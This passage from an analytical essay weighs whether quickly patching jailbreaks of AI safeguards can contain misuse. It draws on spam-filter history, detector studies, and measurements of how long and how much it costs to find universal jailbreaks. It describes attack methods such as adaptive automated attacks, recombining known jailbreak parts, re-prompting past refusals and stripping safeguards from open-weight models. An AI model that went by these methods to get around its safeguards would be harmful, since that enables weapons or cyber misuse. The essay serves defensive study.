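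Finding a universal jailbreak is also slow, which gives the company time to notice. In Anthropic's earlier challenge, each of the four successful testers needed at least 33 hours. They had an automated grader that rated the completeness of their answers, and for one question they needed at least 40 rounds of feedback. A real attacker would have no such grader and would leave many failed attempts for a monitor to find.

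However, the known cases are a biased sample. They come from people who reported or published a jailbreak, or who were caught by a company. Someone who kept a jailbreak secret and wasn't caught would not appear among them, so counting known cases can't show that well-meaning finders outnumber malicious ones.

The argument also depends on well-meaning searchers finding the same jailbreak as the attacker. Suppose an attacker finds jailbreak A and tells nobody. Over the next month, bounty hunters report jailbreaks B and C, and the company patches both within a day. A still works unless the training on B and C happens to cover it. If bounty hunters have a 5% chance of finding A each month, there is a 74% chance they won't have found it after six months. Forum monitoring and sharing between companies don't help either as long as the attacker stays silent, though offline monitoring might.

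Spammers could not keep a trick secret in this way. They could test it on their own accounts, but to make money they had to send it to people who might report it.

### Models that nobody can patch

All of these methods assume the developer runs the model on its own computers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters and run a private copy. The developer can't see what people ask that copy, add a guard to it, ban its users or withdraw it. If someone finds a jailbreak, the developer can release a safer version, but the exposure window never closes because nobody has to switch to it.

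Users can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards, including much of its training to refuse harmful requests. Sometimes they don't need to. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused hacking tasks when UK AISI tested it, but the testers got around this by asking again a few times.

The most capable models so far have been closed, so it matters how far the open ones trail. In July 2026 the UK's AISI estimated the gap in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released through most of 2025. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. In longer simulated attacks on computer networks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. One of those attacks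 had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Other estimates of the gap are similar or somewhat longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability at 6 to 7 months in October 2026. Across subjects, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private tests may be the better guide, since developers can train a model, even by accident, on questions posted online. The US government's testers at CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

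Because of these gaps, fast patching may only delay misuse. A company might block every jailbreak of its best model within hours, but in less than a year an attacker could download a model with the abilities the company was guarding.

A delay can still be valuable. The UK's AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. If an open model catches up after six months, keeping jailbreaks of the closed model rare gives defenders most of that time, while a universal jailbreak circulating from the first week would leave them almost none. AISI measured only hacking, so its figures don't show how much time defenders would have to prepare for AI help with biological weapons.

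How much the time helps defenders depends on how fast they can use it. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, argues that defenders benefit from open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a security breach. A critic replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot.

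A defender who finds a flaw first still has to get the fix to users. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received the update.

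## Do later attacks resemble the ones already seen?

A guard retrained on a jailbreak stops people who keep using that jailbreak. But attackers will later try others, and the patch is worth much less if it doesn't also stop enough of those.

An attacker may reuse a known jailbreak, attaching a new harmful request to the same text. They may vary it, for example by rewording it or disguising a few words. Or they may find a kind of trick that the guard has no examples of. The table uses invented figures to show how a patched guard might do over a month.

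| | Attacks | Blocked | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same jailbreak, new request | 800 | 796 | 4 |
| Variation on a known jailbreak | 190 | 171 | 19 |
| New kind of jailbreak | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 968 | 32 |

The guard misses only 3.2% of all attacks, but an attacker who always uses new kinds of jailbreak gets through nine times out of ten. So it matters both how often new kinds appear and who uses them.

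### Old filters against new spam

In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) studied how spam had changed by testing old and new filters on both old and new spam. They ran each of more than 2.2 million messages through six versions of the free filter SpamAssassin, released from 2002 to 2009. The messages had arrived between 1998 and early 2010 at spam traps, which are email addresses that exist only to attract spam.

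SpamAssassin checks a message against several hundred rules, such as one that looks for misspellings of "Viagra". Each rule that matches adds points, and a message with enough points counts as spam. In each new version, the developers added rules for recent tricks and removed ones they no longer found useful. The researchers turned off blocklists and other outside checks because nobody had kept a full record of what they would have returned in earlier years.

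The rules added in each version matched the most spam around the time of release and less afterwards. Of the six versions, the one from January 2007 performed best on more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but less than 30% of the spam from 2007. The developers had fitted their rules to the previous year's spam, and many spammers soon changed what they sent.

The researchers also measured how common individual signs of spam were before and after SpamAssassin began to detect them.

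| Sign of spam | Detected from | Share of spam before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Outlook message ID | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer gives a suspicious numeric name | 2004 | 1% | 7% |
| Drug name in the sender's name | 2009 | 1% | 8% |

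Most of the signs of spam became rarer, but a few became more common. This may be partly because some were easier for spammers to avoid. A spammer can easily stop writing subject lines in capitals, but one who sends mail from hijacked home computers has less control over how those computers identify themselves.

Filters probably didn't cause the whole decline. Developers write rules for tricks that are popular at the time, and a trick at its peak is likely to become less common anyway. For instance, spammers' use of formatting code to hide words began to fall at the end of 2003, before SpamAssassin had rules for it, although other filters may have caught it earlier.

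Old spam also never disappeared. In 2010, the newest of the six filter versions was the best for only 60% of the spam. Calais Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers didn't know the latest tricks or were still using old bulk mail software. A developer who concentrates on the newest spam could therefore let older spam back in. This may have happened in 2010, when the 2007 version became the best match for a growing share of spam, possibly because some spammers had gone back to tricks that the newest version handled poorly.

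The researchers grouped the messages by which versions caught them. About 41% were "classical" spam, and even the 2002 version caught more than half of these. Another 36% got past nearly every version up to 2004, but the 2007 and 2009 versions caught almost all of them. Across all four groups, the 2002 version caught roughly 30% of the messages and the 2009 version roughly 87%. An unchanged filter would have let most of this spam through, but developers could keep up by releasing new rules every year or two. Retrained statistical filters could react sooner, and Hotmail's experience suggests that this was necessary.

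Spam filter developers also had plenty of warning. SpamAssassin's developers mostly wrote rules for a kind of spam once it made up at least a tenth of the total, but a jailbreak that one person keeps private may never make up a millionth of a company's traffic.

### Ten months of public jailbreaks

The best evidence on how jailbreaks change is *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a study by researchers mostly at the University of California, Berkeley. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, all dated between February and December 2023. The harmless prompts came from WildChat.

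About 900 of the jailbreaks came from forums and prompt-sharing sites. The researchers simulated the other 3,000, using archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on which ones worked. They had 76 jailbreaks from the site and drew ten for each day of the study. They favored the jailbreaks with the most votes half the time, since a beginner would probably find those first, and the ones gaining votes fastest the rest of the time, since an enthusiast might prefer those. When a jailbreak lacked a harmful request, they added one, using a different request each time.

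When a detector was trained on the first month of data and not updated, its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. The detector became less confident about jailbreaks gradually, which suggested a way to keep it up to date with little effort.

The method, called self-training, works as follows:

1. People label all the prompts from the first month, and the researchers train a detector on them.
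2. Over the next week, the detector labels every new prompt as a jailbreak or harmless.
3. The researchers add these prompts to the training data and treat the detector's labels as correct.
4. They train a new detector on everything collected so far and use it for the following week.

A detector retrained only on its own labels can keep up with attacks that change gradually. Suppose the wording of a popular jailbreak changes by a few sentences a week. This week's version is still similar enough to last week's for the detector to recognize it. Retraining then teaches the detector the new sentences, which help it recognize next week's version. After several months the jailbreak may have little in common with the original, but each version differs from the one before by only a week's changes.

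The table gives the share of jailbreaks missed over the study, with the threshold set so that the detector blocked 0.1% of harmless prompts.

| Detector | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.3% |

Paying people to label every prompt made no measurable difference. A detector retrained monthly did as well in the final month as one retrained weekly. At least in this collection of jailbreaks, later attacks resembled earlier ones closely enough for a detector to keep catching them with almost no human help.

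Self-training worked only because the first detector was already good. A self-trained detector that started with a week of human labels instead of a month missed 2.7% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.3%, while retraining on human labels kept the figure at 0.2%. With monthly retraining, the self-trained detector missed 4.4%, hardly better than the 4.5% missed with no retraining. A weaker detector mislabels more examples, and each round of self-training uses those labels as correct.

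The researchers also tried to save computing power by retraining the detector on only the half of the prompts it was least sure about. At a false positive rate of 1%, this detector missed 2.2% of jailbreaks, slightly more than the 2.0% missed by a detector they never retrained. Presumably, the detector was also most likely to have mislabeled the prompts it was least sure about.

Self-training fails when an attack is completely new, because the detector gives it a low score and labels it harmless. Retraining on that label may then make the detector less likely to catch the next such attack. Google faced a similar danger with new spam that few people reported, but it could at least learn from those few reports.

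### Looking for jailbreaks by what they do

The researchers built a second system, Active Monitoring, to find new jailbreaks. It relies on what a reusable jailbreak does, which is to make a model answer many different harmful requests, and ignores what the jailbreak looks like. It works in several steps:

1. An automated tool checks whether the main model's answer was harmful. If it wasn't, the process stops there.
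2. A language model separates the user's prompt into the harmful request and the rest, which might be a jailbreak. It does this correctly about 95% of the time.
3. The system combines the suspected jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, each asking for a different type of harm, and sends them to a small test model. The test model normally refuses all ten.
4. The system counts the types of harm in the answers. If there are at least five, it reports a jailbreak.

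The different types of harm help rule out one kind of false alarm. A long prompt written for a single purpose may lead the test model to ignore the substituted request and answer the original one. All ten answers then contain the same type of harm, so the system doesn't count the prompt as a reusable jailbreak.

On the main collection, Active Monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, with a false positive rate of 1%. The self-trained detector did better on these familiar attacks. But on two kinds of computer-generated jailbreak that were not in the collection, Active Monitoring caught 79% and 51% of the prompts that drew harmful answers, while the self-trained detector caught 14% and 10%.

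Active Monitoring finds many attacks that self-training would learn to ignore, but it still missed almost half of one new kind. It can also miss a jailbreak that works only for one particular request, or one that works on the company's own model but not on the test model. Like other offline monitoring, it misses harmful answers that look innocent.

At a false positive rate of 1%, a service that receives 10 million harmless prompts a day would also get about 100,000 false alarms a day. The researchers suggest using the system to flag possible new threats for human analysts, who could add confirmed jailbreaks to the detector's training data.

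### Does a determined attacker look like this?

The data in *JailbreaksOverTime* mostly represent people who copy jailbreaks from the internet. The 3,000 simulated jailbreaks came from 76 originals, so each original appeared about 39 times on average, attached to different requests. Much of the test therefore measured whether the detector could recognize text it had already seen. The paper also dates each JailbreakChat jailbreak from the day it was most popular and ignores earlier votes, which leaves out any period when only a few people knew about it.

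The researchers included only handwritten jailbreaks that fit into a single message and work for many requests. These limits were sensible because computer-generated attacks took expertise and computing power, conversations with many turns take more effort, and an attack written for one request can't be shared with other people. The researchers also assumed that the attacker either didn't know about the detector or wasn't trying to get past it.

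Those reasons apply much less to someone who has spent months preparing a serious attack. That person would hardly give up because a jailbreak took twenty messages instead of one, and doesn't need to share it with strangers. If the detector blocks one version, they can change it and try again. Professional safeguard testers do all of these things.

Some dangerous people will still resemble the ones in the data. A person who wants to build a weapon but knows little about language models may well start by copying a public jailbreak, and a regularly retrained guard would probably stop it. The results, and Peng and colleagues' 93.6% reduction on unseen variants, are much less informative about someone with the skill or patience to develop a new jailbreak.

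The jailbreaks are also from 2023, when attackers could often get past a model's safeguards with a single clever paragraph. Safeguards have improved a great deal since then, so attackers may now have to look for less familiar tricks.

### The price of a new universal jailbreak

If patching makes new jailbreaks harder to find, it can help even against people who invent their own. The UK AI Security Institute measures this difficulty by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts needed 10 minutes to get past the earlier system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get past the later system's, about 40 times as long.

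The two figures measure rather different things. On the earlier system, the experts used a jailbreak that was already public. On the later one, they had to invent a new one. Copying no longer worked, which is what successful patching should achieve. But the comparison doesn't show how much harder inventing a jailbreak had become, because the experts never had to invent one for the earlier system. It also doesn't isolate the effect of patching, because it compares two different systems, and the institute credits the general progress to better training and extra monitoring layers as well as quick repairs.

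The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, and the jailbroken systems gave answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. It expects a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop one of these jailbreaks.

Progress has also been uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) described one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Recent models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributed the improvement mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, because models that were simply more capable were not much harder to jailbreak.

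FAR.AI instead measured how much money it takes to find a jailbreak. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, its researchers broke known jailbreaks into parts and wrote software to recombine them. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew out harmful information in every subject they tested. They found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one for either model this way would cost more than $14,000.

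This is good evidence that some safeguards can handle variation. The software produced a huge number of combinations, presumably including many the developers had never seen, and the two strongest models withstood them all. But every part belonged to a known class of attack, and the test was not meant to show what happens when someone finds a new part. FAR.AI also warns that skilled attackers could find more jailbreaks than its software did, about ten times as many for some models.

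OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time on high-end chips searching for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The institute's testers still found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before release, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's account. OpenAI fixed the ones they reported, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, which may be one of those the testers found.

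If the institute is right, the next attacks on GPT-5.6 would be "similar" to the earlier ones and still get through. An expert trying to beat a guard will look for a version of the attack that lacks the features the guard has learned.

OpenAI has since made its models themselves more resistant to jailbreaks. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests are OpenAI's own, so the improvement may be smaller against jailbreaks that the company hasn't thought of.

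Anthropic's models show much the same difference between fixed and adaptive attacks. In *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), automated attackers sought help with 7,826 harmful goals. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that kept revising the prompt in response to the model's answers. Franco, who ran the study, concluded that even the best-tested models can still be broken "under sustained automated pressure". More generally, attackers who adapt to a defense have broken many published defenses.

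Some reported jailbreaks matter less than they first appear to. Kovacs wrote in SecurityWeek that after one researcher reported getting past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic replied that some of the examples had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. A count of public claims would therefore overstate the number of useful jailbreaks.

### Rising prices or an endless supply

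Supporters of rapid response can point out that the best-defended systems have become harder to attack. Jailbreaks copied from the internet mostly fail on them, automatic recombination now takes a lot of resources, and experts need hours instead of minutes. A skeptic can reply that the experts still succeed every time. Davies said that whenever defenders made progress, the institute's attackers also developed more sophisticated methods, and that developers were "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries.

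Whether patching keeps up with attackers depends largely on how much longer each patch makes it take to find the next jailbreak. Suppose an expert needs seven hours to find one and the company needs three days to patch it. If each patch doubles the time needed for the next jailbreak, the sixth will take 224 hours, or more than five working weeks, and the company will be patching jailbreaks much faster than the expert can find them. If each patch blocks only the jailbreak it was made for, the sixth will still take seven hours, and the expert can find several while the company is fixing one.

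Nobody has published figures that would settle this question by showing how long the same experts took to find each new jailbreak of one system as its developer patched the earlier ones. OpenAI's work with the institute in 2025 comes closest, but OpenAI did not report how many hours the jailbreaks took to find.

The price would also have to rise faster than attackers' tools improve. FAR.AI's software already automates work that once took a person with some skill, and better software could lower the price again even if nobody discovers a new trick. Today's price of $14,000 would put off most people who jailbreak models out of curiosity, but a small criminal group could afford it.

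## How much harm does one missed attack do?

A spam message that got past the filter did little harm and earned the spammer very little money. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured those earnings.

To measure how often spam leads to a sale, the researchers took over part of an existing operation, the Storm botnet, rather than send spam of their own. A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. Storm's operators sent their orders through intermediary machines. The researchers let Storm infect eight of their computers, which became intermediaries, and altered the orders that passed through them. The botnet sent the same spam to the same people, but the links now led to the researchers' copies of the spammers' websites. Visitors to the fake pharmacy could fill a shopping cart, but they got an error page at the checkout. The researchers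 counted each attempt to check out as a sale.

The table follows the pharmacy spam over 26 days in the spring of 2008.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 |
| Accepted by the recipient's mail server | About 82.7 million |
| Visits to the pharmacy | 10,522 |
| Sales | 28 |

There was one sale for every 12 million messages. The 28 sales would have brought in $2,731.88, of which a spammer working on commission would have kept about half. At the going rate of just under $80 per million messages, sending the spam would have cost more than $25,000, or about $20 for each dollar of commission. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's operators were probably selling the drugs themselves, using computers they had already infected. They warned that their results came from one botnet and might not apply to other spam.

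### Why a leaky filter was good enough

A filter can make spam unprofitable without stopping all of it. Suppose a spammer pays $80 to send a million messages, earns $50 per sale, and makes one sale for every 100,000 messages that reach an inbox. These figures are invented, but the costs and earnings are close to those above.

| Share of spam blocked | Messages reaching inboxes | Sales | Profit per million sent |
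|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000,000 | 10 | $420 |
| 80% | 200,000 | 2 | $20 |
| 90% | 100,000 | 1 | −$30 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 0.1 | −$75 |

A filter that misses one message in ten turns a very profitable business into a losing one, and sending more messages increases the loss. Spammers can respond by sending each message more cheaply, as Storm's operators did, which helps explain why spam kept growing after filters improved. But the margins were thin, and Kanich and colleagues thought spammers might be vulnerable to even modest new defenses.

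Someone who wants to cause a catastrophe doesn't need to make a profit, and one success may be enough. If a guard blocks 90% of their prompts, they can keep trying until something gets through, unless the company catches them first.

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. The cost was high only because there was so much spam. Kanich and colleagues cite an estimate that spammers were sending over 120 billion messages a day in 2008. Even if the worldwide cost was five times the American figure, each message cost the public about a quarter of a cent.

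### How many mistakes a learner needs

A defender who learns from successful attacks must suffer some first. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how systems improve with experience, gives limits on the number.

Suppose an email provider has 1,000 candidate filters and one of them is perfect, but nobody knows which. The provider can use the halving method. For each message, it asks all the remaining candidates and goes with the majority. When the majority turns out to be wrong, the provider discards every candidate that voted with it, which is at least half of them. If there are N candidates at the start, at most N / 2ᵐ remain after m mistakes. The perfect filter always remains, so

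N / 2ᵐ ≥ 1, and therefore m ≤ log₂ N

With 1,000 candidates, successive mistakes reduce the number remaining to at most 500, 250, 125, 62, 31, 15, 7, 3 and then 1, so the provider makes at most nine mistakes, however many messages arrive.

In practice no filter is perfect, and the halving method would eventually discard them all. The multiplicative weights method reduces the influence of a bad filter instead of discarding it:

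1. The provider gives every filter a weight of 1.
2. For each message, it picks a filter at random, favoring those with higher weights, and follows that filter's decision.
3. Once it knows the right answer, it multiplies each filter's weight by e^(−ηℓ). Here ℓ is the loss that following the filter would have caused, and η controls how strongly the method reacts.

Let T be the number of messages and L the largest loss that one message can cause. A theorem by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, which *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates for losses of any size, compares the method with the best single filter. On average, the method's total loss exceeds that filter's by at most

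(ln N) / η + ηL²T / 8

Reacting more strongly reduces the first term, because the provider finds a good filter sooner. It increases the second, because the provider is more easily misled by a few unusual messages. The best choice of η makes the two terms equal, and the limit becomes

L × √(T ln N / 2)

For 10,000 messages and 1,000 filters, this is about 186 L. If L is three seconds of a reader's time, learning which filter to trust adds at most about nine minutes in total. This is an excellent guarantee for spam, and it holds even if a spammer who understands the method chooses every message.

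If L is a disaster, the same formula allows 186 more disasters than the best filter would have let through. Even when a perfect filter is available, the halving method allows nine. These are upper limits, and a real system might do far better, but a guarantee that permits nine disasters is useless. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the limit on the total extra loss keeps rising as T grows, even though the average per message falls toward zero.

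Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake is too costly. They propose judging a system by its chance of getting through every round without a catastrophe. A system that avoids catastrophe 99.9% of the time looks very good on average. Its chance of surviving 10,000 rounds is

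0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.005%

Researchers have studied a system that can ask a mentor what to do before it acts. In the worst case, a system that rarely asks is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor knows how to avoid one. But if the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn, and what is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones, the system can come to do almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

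For a guard classifier, this would mean a person judges each unfamiliar prompt before the model answers it. That could prevent a first disaster, which retraining afterwards can't. But it depends on the guard recognizing which prompts are unfamiliar, and a skilled attacker will try to make a dangerous prompt look like an ordinary one.

### When reacting works as well as planning

Security experts have usually advised companies to look for weaknesses before attackers find them. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) used multiplicative weights to show that reacting to attacks can work almost as well.

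One model of network security represents a company's computer system as a network of steps an attacker can take, such as getting from a web server to the database behind it. In each round, the defender divides a budget among the steps, and spending more on a step makes it more expensive to attack. The attacker sees the division and chooses a path, and the defender then learns which path the attacker took. A reactive defender starts without knowing any of the steps and gradually moves money toward the ones attackers use.

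Barth and colleagues prove that, over T rounds, the attacker's average profit against this defender exceeds the profit against the best fixed division of the budget by at most

B√(ln E / 2T) + B(ln E + c) / T

where B is the budget, E is the number of steps, and c measures how easy the steps are to defend on average. With 1,000 steps, 10,000 rounds and c = 1, the difference is at most 1.9% of the budget. The result is impressive because the comparison is with someone who knew the whole system from the start. The researchers prove a similar result for attackers who care about their return on each dollar spent.

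Reacting can even work better than planning. Suppose a company has 100 equally exposed databases and only one is worth robbing, but the company doesn't know which one. If it plans in advance, it has little choice but to spend 1% of its budget on each. If it reacts instead, it will see which database thieves attack and move most of the budget there.

The theorem's three main assumptions are that the defender can observe attacks, can move its budget without penalty, and can survive the attacks, meaning that no single one is catastrophic. Barth and colleagues give stolen credit card numbers as an example of a loss that a company can survive. A large email provider nearly meets all three conditions. The researchers say that a reactive approach is a poor fit for catastrophic attacks, because there is no "next round" in which to use what the defender has learned.

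The comparison also leaves out how much harm the attacks do. An attacker who takes a given path gains the same reward from it under either defense, so the reward cancels out of the comparison. The theorem therefore shows only that attacks cost nearly as much, on average, as they would under the best fixed defense. Higher costs may deter a thief, but they are less likely to stop someone who wants to kill many people and can afford the attack.

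### One missed prompt is not one catastrophe

These results count against rapid response only if a single missed attack can cause a disaster. Defenders of rapid response can reply that one missed attack usually isn't enough to cause one, at least for biological weapons.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic asked biosecurity specialists how a model might help someone make a weapon. They said the work takes a lot of knowledge and skill, is prone to failure, and often depends on one or more especially difficult steps. Anthropic concluded that AI could contribute mostly by helping repeatedly over a long period. Its safeguards are therefore not meant to block requests for single, widely available facts, such as the chemical formula of a well-known nerve agent, although they often block these too.

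If Anthropic is right, one missed prompt does little harm, because a catastrophe requires a long series of misses that all help the same person. The company can learn from the early misses and patch its safeguards while the attack is still under way.

A missed prompt may also help an attacker less than it seems to. In its public challenge, Anthropic found that answers obtained with jailbreaks usually left out details. Averaged across the eight questions, they scored about 70% as high for detail as answers from a model without safeguards. The testers moved on as soon as an answer passed, so they could probably have gotten more detail. A working jailbreak also didn't make further answers easy to get. Even testers who already had seven answers needed at least three more hours for the last one.

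### Two hundred answers

Suppose someone needs 200 answers from a model and plans to use a new jailbreak to collect them evenly over 60 days. If the company patches the jailbreak on day 10, the attacker has about 33 answers by then. They need another jailbreak to get the rest, and each search for one gives the company another chance to catch them.

The table shows how many answers the attacker has when the patch arrives, depending on how quickly they work.

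| Time planned for collecting all 200 | Patch on day 1 | Patch on day 10 | Patch on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 3 | 33 | 100 |
| 10 days | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 days | 100 | 200 | 200 |

A ten-day patch works well against the slow attacker but has no effect on the other two. Even with a one-day patch, the fastest attacker still gets half the answers. Attackers who know that companies patch jailbreaks have good reason to hurry, so rapid response could make the 60-day plan less common.

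But hurrying has drawbacks for the attacker. Someone who asks 100 dangerous questions a day is easier to notice, although that helps only if staff act within a day or so. The attacker also can't ask about problems that haven't happened yet. If an experiment fails in the third week, they need help with that failure, and the jailbreak they used in the first two days may no longer work. This is probably the best reason to think a non-expert would need help over a long period, but it is less reassuring if a single plan can cover most of the problems, or if the attacker can take the later questions to an open-weight model.

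Anthropic says its safeguards still reduce the risk from short interactions, because they are also meant to block brief requests and because most jailbreaks degrade the answers. But it is less confident about how much they help in these cases, and its main analysis covers only threats that involve weeks or months of contact with a model.

Even the slow attacker keeps the first 33 answers. A company can ban the user and delete the conversation from its own servers, but it can't take back text that someone has copied. If the attacker finds another jailbreak in a few months, they can continue from question 34.

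Short periods of access can therefore add up. Suppose highly effective public jailbreaks are available on one day in every five to ten, the most that Anthropic forecast, and an attacker uses all of those days without getting banned. At the original pace of about three answers a day, they would need 60 days of access, which would take 300 to 600 days to accumulate. At 20 answers a day, they would need ten days of access, which would take 50 to 100 days. The forecast is much more reassuring if something limits how fast an attacker can use the answers, such as the time needed for laboratory work.

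### Biological and cyber misuse

Laboratory work gives a company time to react to biological misuse. An answer about biology does no harm until someone has obtained materials and equipment and made the method work. That may take months, and the person may return to the model with more questions after each failure.

A cyberattack can be much faster. The model may give the attacker a working program to use immediately, and a model acting as an agent might carry out much of the attack itself. Some attacks could be over within hours, while an ordinary patch may take days. Anthropic's claim about repeated help concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it is weak evidence about hacking.

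If a model reveals a software flaw to a hacker, the software's maker can sometimes fix it, which makes the answer useless against everyone who installs the update. There is usually no such fix for knowledge of how to make a pathogen.

Most cybercrime also does limited damage. If a jailbreak helps a criminal steal credit card numbers, the harm is serious for the victims, but society can recover, as it can from the attacks Barth and colleagues had in mind. Reacting after the fact may be good enough for these crimes. Relying on it is much harder when one attack could quickly shut down a power grid or a hospital network, which is why Anthropic's severity scale is based partly on what a jailbreak lets people do.

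### Turning effort and response time into an estimate of risk

Whether a company patches quickly enough therefore depends on the threat. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company could estimate whether its patches are fast enough. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example concerns novices with less than $30,000 who each spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm with a model's help.

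The company first measures how much effort its safeguards demand:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to know.
2. Testers try to get answers from the guarded model, and the company records how many each tester has obtained after each hour of work.
3. When the system would have banned a tester, the company adds the time that it would take to get a new account. A separate team estimates that time.

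The company then estimates the yearly risk as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the expected number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work, and p(t) is the chance that someone who works for time t succeeds. The integral averages that chance over all attackers.

Safeguards affect p(t) by making each stage of the project take longer. If an attacker can use Q answers a day, a project that needs r answers takes r / Q days with an unguarded model. With safeguards it takes r / Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time the attacker spends getting past them. Some attackers will give up before they finish.

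The table gives a simplified example with invented figures. Two people a year make an attempt, a tenth of those who work long enough succeed, and each success kills 10,000 people.

| | No AI | Unguarded model | Guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of work needed | 300 | 40 | 140 |
| Attackers willing to work that long | 2.5% | 30% | 5% |
| Expected successes per year | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Expected deaths per year | 50 | 600 | 100 |

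Without AI, 50 deaths a year would be expected. The unguarded model adds 550 to that number, and the guarded model adds 50. The company would compare the guarded model's 50 additional deaths with the maximum risk it would accept.

The method makes the assumptions explicit, but the answer can depend heavily on figures that nobody knows. If 10% of attackers, rather than 5%, would work for 140 days, the guarded model would add 150 expected deaths a year, three times as many. There are too few such attackers to measure how long they would keep trying, so the company would have to rely on expert judgment. Clymer and colleagues call their own model a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, though they think it is generally better than having no model.

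The simulation estimates how fast the company needs to respond if a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. People begin their projects at random times. When the jailbreak appears, those already working continue from where they are, but at the faster pace that an unguarded model allows. The risk rises gradually because they still need time to finish.

In the researchers' example, the risk passes the acceptable level three months after the jailbreak appears. They assume the company can respond within one month, either by repairing the safeguards or, if that fails, by restricting access to the model. That seems fast enough if the company notices the jailbreak within two months of its appearance.

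The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't encourage more people to try. That may be reasonable for a jailbreak that stays secret, but a widely publicized one could attract people who would not otherwise have tried. If the number of attempts doubled, the risk would pass the acceptable level sooner.

The hypothetical company updates its safeguards every 24 hours using newly discovered jailbreaks. In the tests, it also updates them whenever a tester has obtained three answers, because experts have judged that a novice can't use more than three in a day. That assumption roughly fits the person who wants 200 answers over 60 days, but not the one who collects 100 a day and reads them later.

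Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a case like theirs is hard to make when a few requests can cause significant harm. They leave open the question of threats that develop faster than a company can respond. Against those threats, the company can rely only on the safeguards in place when the attack begins.

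## Can retraining be trusted, and what does it cost ordinary users?

A fast patch helps only if it improves the safeguards. Attackers can corrupt the examples that a classifier learns from, and even an update trained on uncorrupted examples can block more requests from harmless users. The attack success rate on the jailbreak that prompted the update doesn't measure either problem.

### Learning from the attacker's mail

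A spam filter that learns from reported mail gives spammers some say in what it learns next.

Barreno and colleagues imagine a spammer who plans to send the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends innocent messages containing "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only counts words treats the two lines as identical. If it trains on the early messages as legitimate mail, it may let the later advertisement through. The attack works only if the filter retrains before the campaign starts, and it works less well with words such as "Viagra", which are already strong signs of spam.

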